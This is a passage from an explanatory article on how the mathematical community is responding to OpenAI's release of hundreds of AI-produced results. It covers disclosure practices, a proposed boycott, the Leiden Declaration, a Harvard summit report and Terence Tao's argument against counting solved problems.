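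OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used, the number of problems attempted and a log of corrections. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, and it continued to test problems on a private system. Prompts can show checkers how much help the model received. They might also show who posed the more obscure problems. Some were so specific that mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself.

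The Association for Human Mathematics rejects the release altogether. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association calls the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. This position is unsurprising, since its members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. A boycott would remove some of the people best able to find errors before publication.

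A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration is addressed to authors, institutions, governments and companies. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. Human authors remain responsible for errors and missing citations. The declaration also asks professional bodies to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed publications, and to consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments or outside review before submission.

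Clear explanations and exact references would shorten the referee's job, and authors who must answer for every step will probably submit fewer doubtful proofs. Requiring peer review is harder because reviewers already decline most invitations. On its own, this requirement would move unchecked papers from public repositories into journals' queues, where at least readers would not mistake them for established results.

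Harvard's mathematical sciences centre brought 32 mathematicians together on 22 and 23 October to discuss what universities could do. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments change what they reward, that mathematicians build curated repositories of results, and that subject experts guide the growth of formal libraries. If exposition and the upkeep of such libraries counted towards hiring, more people could spend time on them. According to the report, many of the changes may add to the burden on faculty at first.

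### Tao's case against counting solved problems

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October called "Math 2.0", Terence Tao said that further blind optimization of problem-solving alone was "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not where they want to go. Mathematicians who fail at a famous problem often find methods and connections that matter more than the answer, and an AI system that reaches the answer directly may leave those undiscovered.

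Events in the weeks after the release gave him some support. Tao observed that OpenAI's results were generating many fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations than breakthroughs usually do. Specialists also use those meetings to question proofs and find gaps in them, so results nobody discusses are likely to stay unchecked for longer.

His argument is weaker where people need the answer itself. A programmer who wants a faster algorithm would benefit from a correct disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis even if it taught mathematicians nothing else. The companies also have their own reasons to count solved problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* points out that they use mathematical results to advertise their products. Universities can decide to reward explanation over solutions, but companies would still have an incentive to announce the next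 few hundred solved problems.
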